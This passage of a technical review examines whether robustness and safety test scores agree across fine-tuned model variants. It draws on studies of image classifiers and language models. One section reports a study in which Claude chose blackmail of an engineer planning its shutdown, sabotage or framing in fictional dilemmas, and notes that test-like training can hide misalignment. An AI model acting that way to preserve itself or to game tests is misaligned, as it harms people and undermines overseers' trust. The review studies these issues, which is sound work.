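|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
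| 1 | 50 | 57 | 55 | +2 | 47 | 50 | −3 |
| 2 | 60 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 59 | 56 | +3 |
| 3 | 70 | 63 | 65 | −2 | 64 | 62 | +2 |
| 4 | 80 | 69 | 70 | −1 | 67 | 68 | −1 |
| 5 | 90 | 77 | 75 | +2 | 73 | 74 | −1 |

Scores on both tests improve at every checkpoint, and their ordinary correlation is 0.90. The partial correlation is −0.76, because checkpoints that do better than predicted on test A mostly do worse than predicted on test B. The residuals are only one to three points, so a little noise in the scores could completely change the partial correlation.

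### Results for OPT and OLMo2

Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned two families of openly available language models, OPT (2.7 to 30 billion weights) and OLMo2 (7, 13 and 32 billion). They trained a small set of added weights on only 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. Each model read a premise and a hypothesis followed by "Yes or No?" and answered with its next word, so it needed no new layer with random weights. They removed all neutral pairs, leaving two possible answers, so guessing would score 50%.

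They tested each model on whichever of MNLI and SNLI it hadn't trained on, and on six other datasets. SciTail comes from science exams, WNLI is about what a pronoun refers to, and RTE is a general entailment test. HANS, ANLI and PAWS are adversarial. People wrote ANLI to fool earlier models, and PAWS uses scrambled words to make misleading paraphrases. The table shows the average accuracy of the largest model in each family after training on SNLI, using the checkpoint with the best SNLI score from each of three runs.

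| Test | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (in-distribution) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| RTE | 70.7% | 70.9% |
| HANS | 58.8% | 66.7% |
| ANLI | 53.0% | 65.4% |
| WNLI | 52.0% | 73.9% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

The two models are almost equally good on SNLI and MNLI, but OPT is 16 points ahead on SciTail and OLMo2 is 20 points ahead on PAWS. With only one robustness test, either model could look better, depending on which test was chosen.

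The partial correlations had no consistent pattern. Two tests could have a positive partial correlation in one model and a negative one in another. The correlations were no stronger on average in larger models, and fine-tuning on MNLI instead of SNLI made no substantial difference. Boglioni and colleagues conclude that agreement between two tests seems to depend on the model and the training data, not only on the tests themselves.

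### Chance-level scores, dependent checkpoints and three runs

Noise would also make the signs of the correlations change from model to model. Seven robustness tests form 21 pairs, and measuring each pair across seven models and two training sets gives 294 partial correlations. If all the true values were zero, about half of the 294 estimates would be negative.

Many of the scores are close to chance. The OPT models average within four points of 50% on WNLI, ANLI and PAWS, whatever their size or training set, and 15 of the 21 test pairs for OPT include at least one of these three. If a model is guessing, changes in its score between checkpoints are weak evidence of how well it handles the test. Boglioni and colleagues list the chance level in their tables but don't discuss its effect on the correlations. They also ran the experiment with 64 and 32 training examples, which leaves even more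 scores near chance.

This also weakens the finding about size. After training on MNLI, OLMo2 13B scored 61.2% on MNLI itself, against 75.1% for the 7B model, and 57% or less on all seven robustness tests. A trend across the three sizes is hard to see because the 13B model, the middle one, barely learned the task.

Neighbouring checkpoints aren't independent either, because their weights are nearly the same. If a and b are the correlations between one checkpoint's residual and the next one's on the two tests, n checkpoints are worth roughly

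n × (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

independent ones. With 100 checkpoints and a = b = 0.9, that is about 10. Two unrelated tests could then easily have a correlation anywhere between −0.61 and 0.61, compared with ±0.20 for 100 independent checkpoints. The problem is probably worse for OLMo2, whose scores change smoothly over a run, than for OPT, whose scores jump around. The paper doesn't discuss this dependence.

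Three runs per model provide some independent evidence, but the runs can differ greatly. OLMo2 32B averaged 81.8% on SNLI after training on MNLI, with a standard deviation of 24.8 points. Two runs near 96% and one near 53% would give those figures. Boglioni and colleagues report this spread, but they fit each prediction curve to all three runs together. A run that stays above the curve on two tests will make their scores seem correlated, even if the scores never move together within a run.

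The design also can't show whether the tests would agree across finished variants. Suppose that in every run, the scores on two tests peak halfway and then decline, while the in-distribution score stays level. The residuals on both tests would be high in the middle and low at the end, giving a positive partial correlation. The finished variants could still rank in unrelated orders on the two tests. Boglioni and colleagues worked within single runs so that differences in model size and quality couldn't create a correlation, and the design achieves that. They don't consider whether the result applies when choosing among finished models.

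The limitations they do discuss are the lack of larger models, the restriction to natural language inference, and the possibility that the models saw the test data during pretraining. Their checks for this last problem were mostly inconclusive, though they found no sign that the models had memorised the tests. They also found that replacing the smooth prediction curves with straight lines made little difference.

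The accuracies in the table are still enough to support the advice to use several robustness tests. The claim that two tests really agree in one model and conflict in another needs stronger evidence, such as the same signs reappearing in new runs.

### Large swings between pretraining checkpoints

A later study, *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), followed checkpoints from pretraining instead of fine-tuning and found changes far too large to be noise. It tested two families of open models, OLMo3 and Apertus, on problems with a tempting wrong answer. One prompt gives a series of sums whose answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on, then a sum that breaks the pattern. OLMo3-32B got 81% of these right after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests were stable throughout pretraining.

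The researchers then checked whether a checkpoint that is robust on one dataset is also robust on others. In one set of tests, the model has to follow examples in the prompt whose labels are swapped, so that good reviews count as negative. Across checkpoints, scores on two sets of film reviews, SST-2 and IMDB, had a correlation of only 0.43. Scores on reviews had almost no correlation with scores on sorting texts by topic. Scores on paraphrased versions of the same dataset, however, correlated strongly. Since the differences between checkpoints reappear on reworded examples, noise can't be the main reason for the weak correlations between datasets.

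Wen and colleagues suggest that the two sets of reviews differ in how strongly their wording biases the model towards the usual label. IMDB reviews are much longer and contain more words like "happy" and "sad". Two tests of the same skill can thus give conflicting results because they contain different shortcuts.

Unlike Boglioni and colleagues, they found higher correlations in larger models. This may be partly because small models always fail some of the tests, and a score that never changes can't correlate with other scores. OLMo3-7B, for example, stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout pretraining.

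The researchers picked one checkpoint that did consistently well across the whole set of tests, at 4.5 trillion tokens, and one that did consistently badly, at 4.9 trillion, and trained both further. After training on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general training, the earlier one was also more robust to attacks that write the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue (53% against 21%). The main comparison used only two checkpoints, but the result suggests that doing well on many tests is a better guide to performance after further training than a high score on one.

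### Effective robustness that fades during fine-tuning

Stopping fine-tuning at a different point can change how robust a model appears, even with the same base model and recipe. *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning* (Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues, 2021) tracked the effective robustness of image classifiers during fine-tuning, meaning how far their out-of-distribution accuracy exceeded the level usual for models with the same in-distribution accuracy. In pretrained models, effective robustness rose until partway through fine-tuning, then gradually declined, usually to about zero. Models trained from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any point.

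Ordinary accuracy on the unfamiliar images kept rising while effective robustness fell. The trend line that the researchers fitted for ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test, shows how this can happen:

logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.9225 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.4896

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. The line predicts 62.8% on ImageNetV2 for a model with 75% on ImageNet, and 75.2% for one with 85%. Suppose a checkpoint halfway through a run scores 75% on ImageNet and 66% on ImageNetV2, and the final checkpoint scores 85% and 75.2%. The earlier one has an effective robustness of about +3 points and the final one has none, yet the final one gets 9 points more of the unfamiliar images right. A team that ranks variants by effective robustness could end up choosing the one that had trained least.

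How much effective robustness fades also depends on the test. One large BiT model ended fine-tuning with none on ImageNetV2 but still had some on ObjectNet and ImageNet-R. The researchers don't know why. At its peak, the most accurate of the effectively robust models got different images right than ordinary classifiers did. It correctly labelled 237 images, about 10% of those that every model in a large comparison set had got wrong.

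Damage to what the model learned in pretraining can't fully explain why effective robustness fades during fine-tuning. In most of the BiT experiments, Andreassen and colleagues trained only the final layer and left the pretrained weights unchanged, and effective robustness still faded. When they mixed pretraining images into the fine-tuning of a smaller network, its accuracy on the pretraining task stayed at 63%, compared with 39% without the mixing, but it didn't retain any more effective robustness.

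In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues fine-tuned an image model on one style of picture, such as clip art, and tested it on others. Accuracy on the unfamiliar styles rose with in-distribution accuracy and then levelled off, declining only slightly after the model had converged. This result is compatible with the earlier study's, though they seem to conflict, because Li and colleagues measured plain accuracy, which also kept rising in the earlier study.

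Li and colleagues found a clear decline on a different kind of test, which uses tiny changes to an image to cause a mistake. On Caltech256, a set of everyday photographs, accuracy under this attack rose to about 25% by step 400 and then fell to about 10%, while ordinary accuracy climbed to about 90%. Stopping near step 400 would therefore give a better result on this test, but continuing would give higher ordinary accuracy. The researchers tested the attacks and the unfamiliar styles on different datasets, so the data may explain part of the difference between those two results.

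In language models, plain accuracy on unfamiliar problems can also fall during fine-tuning. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes runs in which this accuracy peaked early, for example a fifth of the way through, and then declined while in-distribution accuracy kept rising. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025) reports that scores on unfamiliar reasoning problems peaked before the end of fine-tuning.

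The most detailed evidence on when different tests peak comes from models that match pictures with text. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Onda, Bailey and Farrell (2026) fine-tuned six such models on ImageNet with four methods, for a total of 24 runs. From each run they selected the checkpoint best at matching ImageNet pictures to class names. They then looked at a different skill, matching pictures to descriptions that leave out the name, such as "a bird with" followed by a list of features.

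The score for this skill peaked before the selected checkpoint in 11 of 24 cases on ImageNet itself, in 40 of 72 on altered or newly collected versions of ImageNet, and in 65 of 72 on separate sets of birds and butterflies. Some early peaks will occur by chance, because noise can put the highest score anywhere in a run. But chance alone doesn't easily explain the difference between 40 and 65, because both figures come from the same runs and selected checkpoints. The drops were mostly small. In 54 of the 65 cases, the score had fallen by more than half a point by the selected checkpoint, and the median drop was between 1.2 and 1.7 points, depending on the method.

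Onda and colleagues also found a possible reason why different scores decline together. In a related set of runs, models whose weights moved further between the peak and the selected checkpoint tended to lose more on unfamiliar datasets. The losses correlated with weight movement at 0.50 for matching descriptions and 0.73 for matching names. These correlations compare models that differ in size and pretraining, each with one run per setting, so they can't show that the movement caused the losses. If it did, variants trained for different lengths of time could agree across tests simply because some had moved further than others. The team can rule this out by stopping all twenty variants at the same point before comparing them.

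## Changing the fine-tuning data or method

A team that is unhappy with its robustness scores can change the fine-tuning data or method instead of trying more seeds. It can train on different data, distort the training images, update fewer layers, or add examples that resemble the test its variants are failing. These changes can move a score much further than a new seed would, and they may move several scores together even where new seeds do not.

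### 31,000 fine-tuned image models

Wenzel, Dittadi and colleagues (2022) ran the largest study of such changes, *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning*. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 image classifiers from nine base models already trained on ImageNet. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data, the augmentation (random distortion of the training images), and whether training updated the whole network or only its last layer. They used 36 datasets grouped into ten tasks, and datasets in the same task share labels. DomainNet, for example, has photographs, sketches and clip art of the same kinds of object. Fine-tuning on one dataset and testing on another gave 172 dataset pairs.

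For each pair, Wenzel and colleagues computed the Spearman correlation between various measures and accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset, then averaged the results so that each task counted equally. In-distribution accuracy was the best predictor available from a single dataset, with an average correlation of 0.49, followed by accuracy on artificially corrupted copies of the in-distribution images, at 0.44. But after they removed the part of robustness that in-distribution accuracy predicts, the correlation for corrupted images fell to 0.01. A team that already knows its variants' in-distribution accuracy would therefore learn almost nothing from the corruption test about how they handle real images of a new kind.

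Accuracy on other unfamiliar datasets from the same task was the best predictor, and it remained useful after the same adjustment. This is some of the strongest evidence that robustness test scores can correlate, but it doesn't quite fit the team's question because the predictor was an average over all the remaining datasets in the task. Averaging partly cancelled out the quirks of individual datasets, so a single robustness test would probably predict less well.

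The correlations also pool all nine base models, so some of the agreement may come from differences between them. Wenzel and colleagues didn't report correlations within each base model, although their design included 24 recipes per base model on each full training set, about as many as the team has variants. Some recipes never converged, and these could raise the correlations just as failed seeds do. They ran each recipe only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of a recipe from the effect of its seed.

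The averages combine tasks with very different results. On DomainNet, accuracy on the unfamiliar dataset rose steadily with in-distribution accuracy. On Terra Incognita, whose datasets are photographs of wild animals from different locations, the models either failed at the new location or showed no clear pattern. Wenzel and colleagues never found accuracy on unfamiliar datasets falling systematically as in-distribution accuracy rose.

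SVIRO, a set of computer-generated images of car interiors, is the closest match to the team's situation. Most models scored near 100% on the car they were trained on, but their scores on other cars varied widely. The order of the models on unfamiliar data looked largely random from one pair of datasets to the next. Wenzel and colleagues therefore reject the explanation that the training data in such cases was just too easy to separate good models from bad ones, because the same models should then have done best on every unfamiliar dataset.

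Some relationships changed sign between tasks. Well-calibrated models, whose stated confidence matched their accuracy, tended to be more robust on Terra Incognita but less robust on FMoW, a set of satellite images. A team that had learned from one task to prefer well-calibrated models would have chosen badly on the other.

Augmentation affected the tests unevenly. With the full training sets, it raised in-distribution accuracy by only 0.11 points, which could be chance. It raised accuracy by 6.63 points on corrupted images and by 1.99 points on the unfamiliar real datasets. The larger gain was on corrupted images, the test that most resembles the training distortions.

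### Training every layer or only the last

Some changes raise one score and lower another. In an early example, *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with linear probing, which trains only the last layer. Averaged over ten robustness tests, full fine-tuning had higher in-distribution accuracy than linear probing (85% versus 83%) but lower out-of-distribution accuracy (59% versus 66%).

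Their explanation is that full fine-tuning changes how the network processes inputs that resemble the training data, but barely changes how it processes other inputs. The last layer then adapts to the changed features, so it no longer suits the features of those other inputs.

A model with three weights can show the effect. It combines two inputs into a feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies the feature by a final weight v. Suppose the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ and pretraining has found b₁ = b₂ = 1, so setting v = 2 would make the model perfect. In the fine-tuning data, x₂ is always zero.

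- Linear probing changes only v, and settles on v = 2. The model is now right for every input, including those where x₂ isn't zero.
- Full fine-tuning from v = 0, in very small steps, changes v and b₁ together until their product is 2. This happens at about v = 1.25 and b₁ = 1.6. Because x₂ is always zero, b₂ gets no correction and stays at 1.

The fully fine-tuned model makes no errors on the training data, but it multiplies x₂ by 1.25 instead of 2. Kumar and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for two-layer linear networks. They also find that stopping early doesn't solve the problem, because full fine-tuning doesn't match linear probing on distant data at any point in the run.

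The effect depends on the test. On CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected set of images very similar to the training data, full fine-tuning did better than linear probing, which trains only the last layer. The same choice of method can therefore move scores on two robustness tests in opposite directions if one test is close to the training data and the other is far from it. Full fine-tuning could also do better when the pretrained features were weaker. This may be why Wenzel and colleagues, who used other base models, found full fine-tuning better on most tasks when they had plenty of data. With only ten images per class, linear probing did better on 40% of their tasks.

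Kumar and colleagues also improved both scores by training the last layer first and then the whole network. In the example above, the second stage would start from v = 2 with no error left to correct, so it would leave the good features unchanged. On the real datasets, this method beat full fine-tuning by 1 point in distribution and 10 points on the robustness tests.

### Fine-tuning on one robustness test

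A more direct intervention is to train on a robustness test's own data and see what happens to the other tests. Hwang, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness After Fine-Tuning*, built a benchmark for this called ImageNet-RIB. It uses eight variations on ImageNet. The researchers fine-tune a model on one of them, test it on the other seven, and repeat the process until each has served as the training set. The score for training on dataset i is the average change in accuracy on the others:

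RIᵢ = (1/7) Σⱼ≠ᵢ [accuracy on j after training on i − accuracy on j before]

For a model pretrained on the standard ImageNet set of about a million images, the effect of fine-tuning depended heavily on the dataset used. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-C, the corrupted images, raised average accuracy on the other seven datasets by 5.9 points, and fine-tuning on sketches raised it by 4.4. Accuracy fell by 2.7 points after fine-tuning on ObjectNet and by 4.0 after fine-tuning on ImageNet-A, which contains photographs that earlier classifiers got wrong.

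Training on ImageNet-C also improved accuracy on the cartoon and drawing versions of ImageNet, but training on those versions didn't improve accuracy on ImageNet-C. A correlation can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. Hwang and colleagues attribute the difference to the variety of corruptions in ImageNet-C. All three sets alter the same ImageNet validation photographs, so some of the benefit may come from seeing the same pictures in training, but that alone would have helped in both directions.

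The choice of base model made the largest difference. The table compares five base models with the same design. The accuracies are averages over the eight datasets, calculated from the scores and changes that Hwang and colleagues report. AugReg combines augmentation with other measures against overfitting.

| Pretraining data | Before fine-tuning | After full fine-tuning | After training the last layer only |
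|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K, with AugReg | 41.8% | 43.1% | 42.5% |
| ImageNet-21K | 48.9% | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| ImageNet-21K, with AugReg | 56.6% | 51.1% | 56.3% |
| OpenAI's 400 million images | 60.6% | 22.6% | 58.6% |
| LAION-2B (2 billion images) | 60.4% | 22.3% | 58.4% |

The two models with the most pretraining data were the most robust before fine-tuning and by far the least robust after it. The same two models remained the most robust when only the last layer was trained, though models trained this way usually learned the new dataset less well. A team can't rank base models by robustness without also specifying the fine-tuning method.

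Kumar and colleagues' two-step recipe barely helped here. The LAION-2B model still lost 37.1 points, compared with 38.1 under ordinary full fine-tuning. This makes sense if the recipe works by replacing a random last layer with a trained one, because all of Hwang and colleagues' models already had a trained ImageNet classifier. The cause of the collapse is unclear. It also occurred at a much lower learning rate, and the affected models learned the new data more slowly than the others, which is evidence against simple overfitting. Small fine-tuning sets made the collapse worse. A team should leave variants that collapse like this out of its correlations, just as it would leave out failed seeds.

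### Why agreement can end when a test becomes a target

Suppose a variant's scores on tests A and B both depend on a shared trait S, such as paying attention to grammar. Each score also depends on a knack that helps on that test alone:

A = S + a

B = S + b

Suppose S has a variance of 4 across the variants, a and b each have a variance of 1, and all three are uncorrelated. The scores on the two tests then have a correlation of 4/5, or 0.8. The team retrains half of its variants on examples like those in test A, and their A scores rise by 20 points.

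If the whole gain is in the knack a, test B doesn't change. The variance of A rises by 100, because half the variants are now 10 points further above the average and half 10 points further below it. The covariance is still 4, so the correlation across all the variants becomes

r = 4 / √(105 × 5) = 0.17

If the gain is in S instead, B also rises by 20 points. The two variances and the covariance each increase by 100, and the correlation becomes 104/105, or 0.99.

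The original correlation of 0.8 is compatible with either outcome. It is enough to choose among existing variants, since one that scores 4 points above average on A will score about 3.2 points above average on B. But training on A-like examples adds a new source of variation, and the old correlation doesn't measure how much of it the two tests share. A change can also raise two scores that are nearly unrelated across seeds, as averaging the ResNet-50s' predictions did.

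### Training Claude on cases like the test

In one set of experiments at the AI company Anthropic, most of the gain seems to have been specific to the target. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's language model, Claude. The main tests put the model in a fictional dilemma with a goal and an unethical way to reach it. In one, the model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option in 22% of cases on average.

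The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 invented dilemmas with the same structure, keeping only responses in which the assistant behaved well, but the rate fell only to 15%. They then had the model write its responses under extra instructions that led it to reason about ethics, and removed those instructions before training. This cut the rate to about 3%, and a larger dataset of the same kind (85 million tokens) cut it to about 1%.

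Another dataset was much less like the test. In its conversations, the user faces the dilemma and the assistant only gives advice. Training on 3 million tokens of this data achieved the same improvement as the 85 million.

Models trained on the different sets differed more clearly on a separate automated audit, which looks for a wider range of bad behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues report that training on test-like dilemmas did not reduce misalignment on the audit's measures. The model trained on advice scored best overall, ahead of the models trained on the smaller and larger sets of dilemmas. Two variants with nearly the same score on the dilemmas could therefore differ on the audit, depending on how they were trained. The researchers add that training on test-like cases makes misalignment harder to detect, because the model stops misbehaving on the test while most of the misalignment remains.

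Using training data unlike the test wasn't enough on its own. To make the advice data, the researchers also had Claude rewrite each response to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of unethical choices was 19%, barely better than with no training. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone. It is uncertain how far the result generalises, because the comparison of audit scores involves only a few models from one company and used an older version of the audit.

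The same work also includes an example of correlated test results. The researchers trained a series of models on different mixtures of documents about the constitution, including fictional stories. Models that remembered the constitution better also answered open-ended questions about their values better and were less likely to blackmail, though the documents weren't written to resemble the blackmail test. But models trained on more text tended to do better, so the correlation may mostly reflect the amount of training.

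### A change that raised most alignment scores

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found a much broader effect in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*. They compared two models from the same starting point. Both were trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces responses and training reinforces those that score well. For one model, 5% of the training consisted of realistic conversations in which it was rewarded for traits such as honesty, fairness and caution. The other received only ordinary training, using the same amount of computing power.

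The researchers then ran both models on 53 tests that others had built, covering topics including deception, cheating on coding tasks and medical advice. The model with the extra training did better on 44 of them, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 points. After correction for the number of tests, 30 of the improvements and 3 of the declines were statistically significant.

These tests correlate only weakly across OpenAI's released models, at 0.107 on average, but most of them still improved together. Under the equations above, this would happen if released models differ mainly in test-specific abilities while the new training changes something the tests share. A further experiment supports this, because the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health when the 5% consisted only of health conversations. The reward also mattered. A model trained on the same conversations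 but rewarded for general helpfulness showed no significant improvement on a representative set of ten tests.

Many alignment tests count refusal as a good answer, so the trained model may have scored higher because it refused more often. It refused 23.9% of the time on these tests, compared with 13.2% for the other model. But among cases where neither model refused, the trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests. The gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on the 16 tests drawn from real user conversations. The error bars account for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs, so some of the differences could be due to luck in training.

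Whether scores fall together can depend on how the model was trained before fine-tuning. Jagadeesh and colleagues fine-tuned two models on the same harmful data to make them give bad medical advice. In the model that hadn't been through reinforcement learning, the score on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, fell by 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, and scores on two general alignment tests fell by 0.36 and 0.46. In the model that had received the beneficial training, the HealthBench score fell by 0.31, but the general scores fell by only 0.08 and 0.07. The first model had also missed the ordinary reinforcement learning, so the difference may not come from the beneficial conversations in particular.

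### Safety tests across variants of one language model

Few studies score many variants of one language model on several alignment or robustness tests, and fewer report how the scores correlate. Most studies compare a handful of models before and after a single change. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), for instance, tracks one model through safety training and then through fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Scores on two outside safety benchmarks, WildChat and StrongREJECT, improved after the safety training and dropped back towards their starting level after the fine-tuning. The two scores moved together across these large changes, but three versions of a model are too few to show whether the benchmarks would rank similar variants in the same order.

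Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, come closest to the study the team needs. They fine-tuned each of four chat models on five harmless datasets with four settings, giving twenty variants per model, and scored them on four sets of unsafe requests. They don't report correlations between the four sets, but they show that the choice of set can reverse the conclusion about whether a fine-tuned model is safer than the original. After training on school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave fewer harmful answers than the original on SORRY-Bench but more on BeaverTails-Intent. The trends during training were nevertheless similar on all four sets, with harmful answers generally becoming less common in later epochs.

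Grading can also create false agreement between scores. Some variants trained on multiple-choice questions replied to unsafe requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge marked many of these meaningless replies as harmful. One 4-billion-parameter Qwen variant appeared to give harmful answers 49% of the time, up from 27% before fine-tuning. The same judge graded all four sets, so a variant that answers in single letters could look unsafe on every one. The scores would then correlate because of a shared grading error, and adding more benchmarks with the same judge wouldn't reveal it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend measuring how coherent the answers are as well as how safe they are.

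## Comparing models with different pretraining

Robustness scores correlate most strongly across models that have little in common. Across hundreds of models that differ in design, size and training, ordinary accuracy can predict accuracy on unfamiliar data almost perfectly. If it predicts scores on two robustness tests this well, those scores must also correlate strongly with each other. The same tests can still show near-zero correlations among BERT variants.

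### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues trained more than 3,000 models for image tasks. For each pair of datasets, they trained a varied set of models on the first, tested every model on held-out examples from both, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale. The models included large neural networks, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label a picture by finding similar ones in the training set. R² in the table is the squared correlation between the two accuracies.

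| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, newly collected photographs | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| CIFAR-10 | Added fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| CIFAR-10 | Altered brightness | 519 | 0.940 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 219 | 0.996 |
| FMoW satellite images | Later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam animal photographs, pretrained models | New camera locations | 66 | 0.881 |
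| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | New camera locations | 63 | 0.536 |

These figures relate each robustness test to ordinary accuracy, not to another robustness test. But a partial correlation can't fall below −1, which sets a minimum for the correlation between tests A and B when ordinary accuracy is I:

r_AB ≥ r_AI r_BI − √[(1 − r_AI²)(1 − r_BI²)]

For CIFAR-10.2 and fog, the minimum is about 0.99 if both fits use the same models.

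Miller and colleagues also varied the models' settings, length of training and amount of training data. Each change moved models along the CIFAR-10.2 line but rarely off it.

Their explanation starts from a simple classification problem. Each example is a list of d numbers, x, with a label y of +1 or −1. The examples of each class form a round cloud with centre yμ and spread σ. In the unfamiliar data, the centre moves to y(αμ + βΔ), where Δ is a random direction, and the spread becomes γσ. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum, θ·x, and answers with its sign. If θ has length 1, then

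probit(ordinary accuracy) = θ·μ/σ

probit(unfamiliar accuracy) = (α/γ) × probit(ordinary accuracy) + (β/γσ) × θ·Δ

The first term of the second equation gives the line, and the second term is the classifier's deviation from it. The deviation depends on how closely θ aligns with the direction of the shift. It is tiny when there are many dimensions, because a random direction is then nearly perpendicular to any fixed one.

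The same equation shows why two tests can stop giving similar rankings when the variants have equal ordinary accuracy. The first term is then the same for every variant, so the ranking depends only on θ·Δ_A on one test and θ·Δ_B on the other, where Δ_A and Δ_B are the tests' shift directions. If the classifiers differ from one another in many directions, the two rankings will be almost unrelated.

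Real classifiers show the same contrast. The R² between ImageNet and ImageNetV2 accuracy is 0.996 across Miller and colleagues' 219 models, but below 0.01 across the 1,000 networks that Jordan trained with different seeds. Part of that drop is noise, since Jordan's networks barely differed in ordinary accuracy, but models can also deviate from a near-perfect line by more than the R² suggests. If most models score between 50% and 84% on a robustness test, a model near 80% typically deviates from the line by about 1.4 points even when R² is 0.99. A deviation of that size hardly matters when comparing a model at 60% with one at 80%. However, the team's twenty variants could all lie within three points of the line and still rank in any order.

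### Choosing a different base model

Pretraining sometimes moves a model along the line and sometimes onto a different one. Miller and colleagues found that networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or FMoW scored higher than networks trained from scratch, but stayed on the same line. On iWildCam, which uses photographs from fixed wildlife cameras, the pretrained networks had a separate line, and a fine-tuning setting that penalises large weights shifted it. They suggest this is because ImageNet shows animals and objects from many more angles than the iWildCam training cameras do. In terms of the equation, pretraining can provide information about Δ. When it does, θ·Δ is no longer a matter of chance, and all the variants of one base model may share an advantage.

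The choice of base model can make a large difference to robustness scores. Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection*, fine-tuned 100 pretrained image models and tested them on pictures whose style or source was absent from the fine-tuning data. On OfficeHome, a set of pictures of everyday objects in four styles, ordinary fine-tuning of a ResNet-50 gave 62.7% accuracy. The best of many special training algorithms raised that to 64.7%, while ordinary fine-tuning of a large vision transformer gave 87.4%. The same transformer also gave the best result on two of the other three datasets in that comparison, and a smaller version did so on the third.

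Robustness tests do agree when the models compared have different pretraining, and a team that hasn't yet chosen a base model can use this agreement. It comes largely from general ability, since bigger models with more pretraining data did better on nearly every test. It is little evidence that the tests would agree on two base models of the same size and pretraining data, and no evidence that they would agree on twenty variants of one of them.

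### Camelyon17 and Gaussian noise

Some tests don't follow the line even when the models vary widely. In Camelyon17, models decide whether images of tissue from breast cancer patients contain tumour. The unfamiliar images come from a hospital that supplied no training data and has its own staining and imaging methods. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging ten training runs of each model didn't remove the variation, so random seeds alone don't explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't strengthen the correlation either.

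For CIFAR-10 images with random noise added independently to every pixel, R² was only 0.44. It rose to 0.93 when Miller and colleagues used noise with the same statistical pattern as the images, in which neighbouring pixels tend to vary together. Their equation assumes that the shift changes the data cloud's size but not its shape, and the second kind of noise comes closer to meeting that condition. A team can't use this condition to predict which real tests will have a high R².

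Even a test that follows the line can contain a large subset of examples that doesn't. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded which of up to 4,200 models got each unfamiliar example right. They then searched for the subset of examples on which accuracy correlated most negatively with ordinary accuracy, and checked the result on models left out of the search.

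One task was to decide whether a chest X-ray showed any abnormality, and the test used X-rays from a new hospital system. Accuracy on the whole test had a correlation of 0.86 with ordinary accuracy, but accuracy on a subset with 77% of the X-rays had a correlation of −0.60. The overall correlation is positive only because accuracy on the remaining 23% rises steeply with ordinary accuracy. Its covariance with ordinary accuracy must be more than three times the magnitude of the larger subset's to outweigh it.

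Two checks make it unlikely that the negative correlation is purely due to chance, even though a search through thousands of examples could easily find one. The pattern held for models outside the search, and random subsets of the same sizes kept the strong positive correlation. The selected subsets also aren't just the hard cases, because the most often misclassified examples had a correlation near zero. Their size varied greatly between datasets. In PACS, which tests on sketches, a clearly negative correlation appeared only in subsets of up to about 6% of the test set.

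The choice of test examples can therefore determine whether two tests agree. If one robustness test resembled the selected X-rays and another resembled the rest, they would rank the same models in roughly opposite orders. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* goes further and attributes the line itself to poorly chosen tests, in which the shortcuts from training mostly still work. On that view, many tests agree with ordinary accuracy because they barely test robustness to shortcuts.

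### When better ordinary accuracy means worse robustness

Pooling models with different pretraining can also hide a negative correlation among models built on the same base model. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, took ten copies of a network that differed only in their pretraining seed. They retrained only the last layer of each copy on Camelyon17, using ten seeds and one to ten passes through the data for each seed, which gave 100 classifiers per copy.

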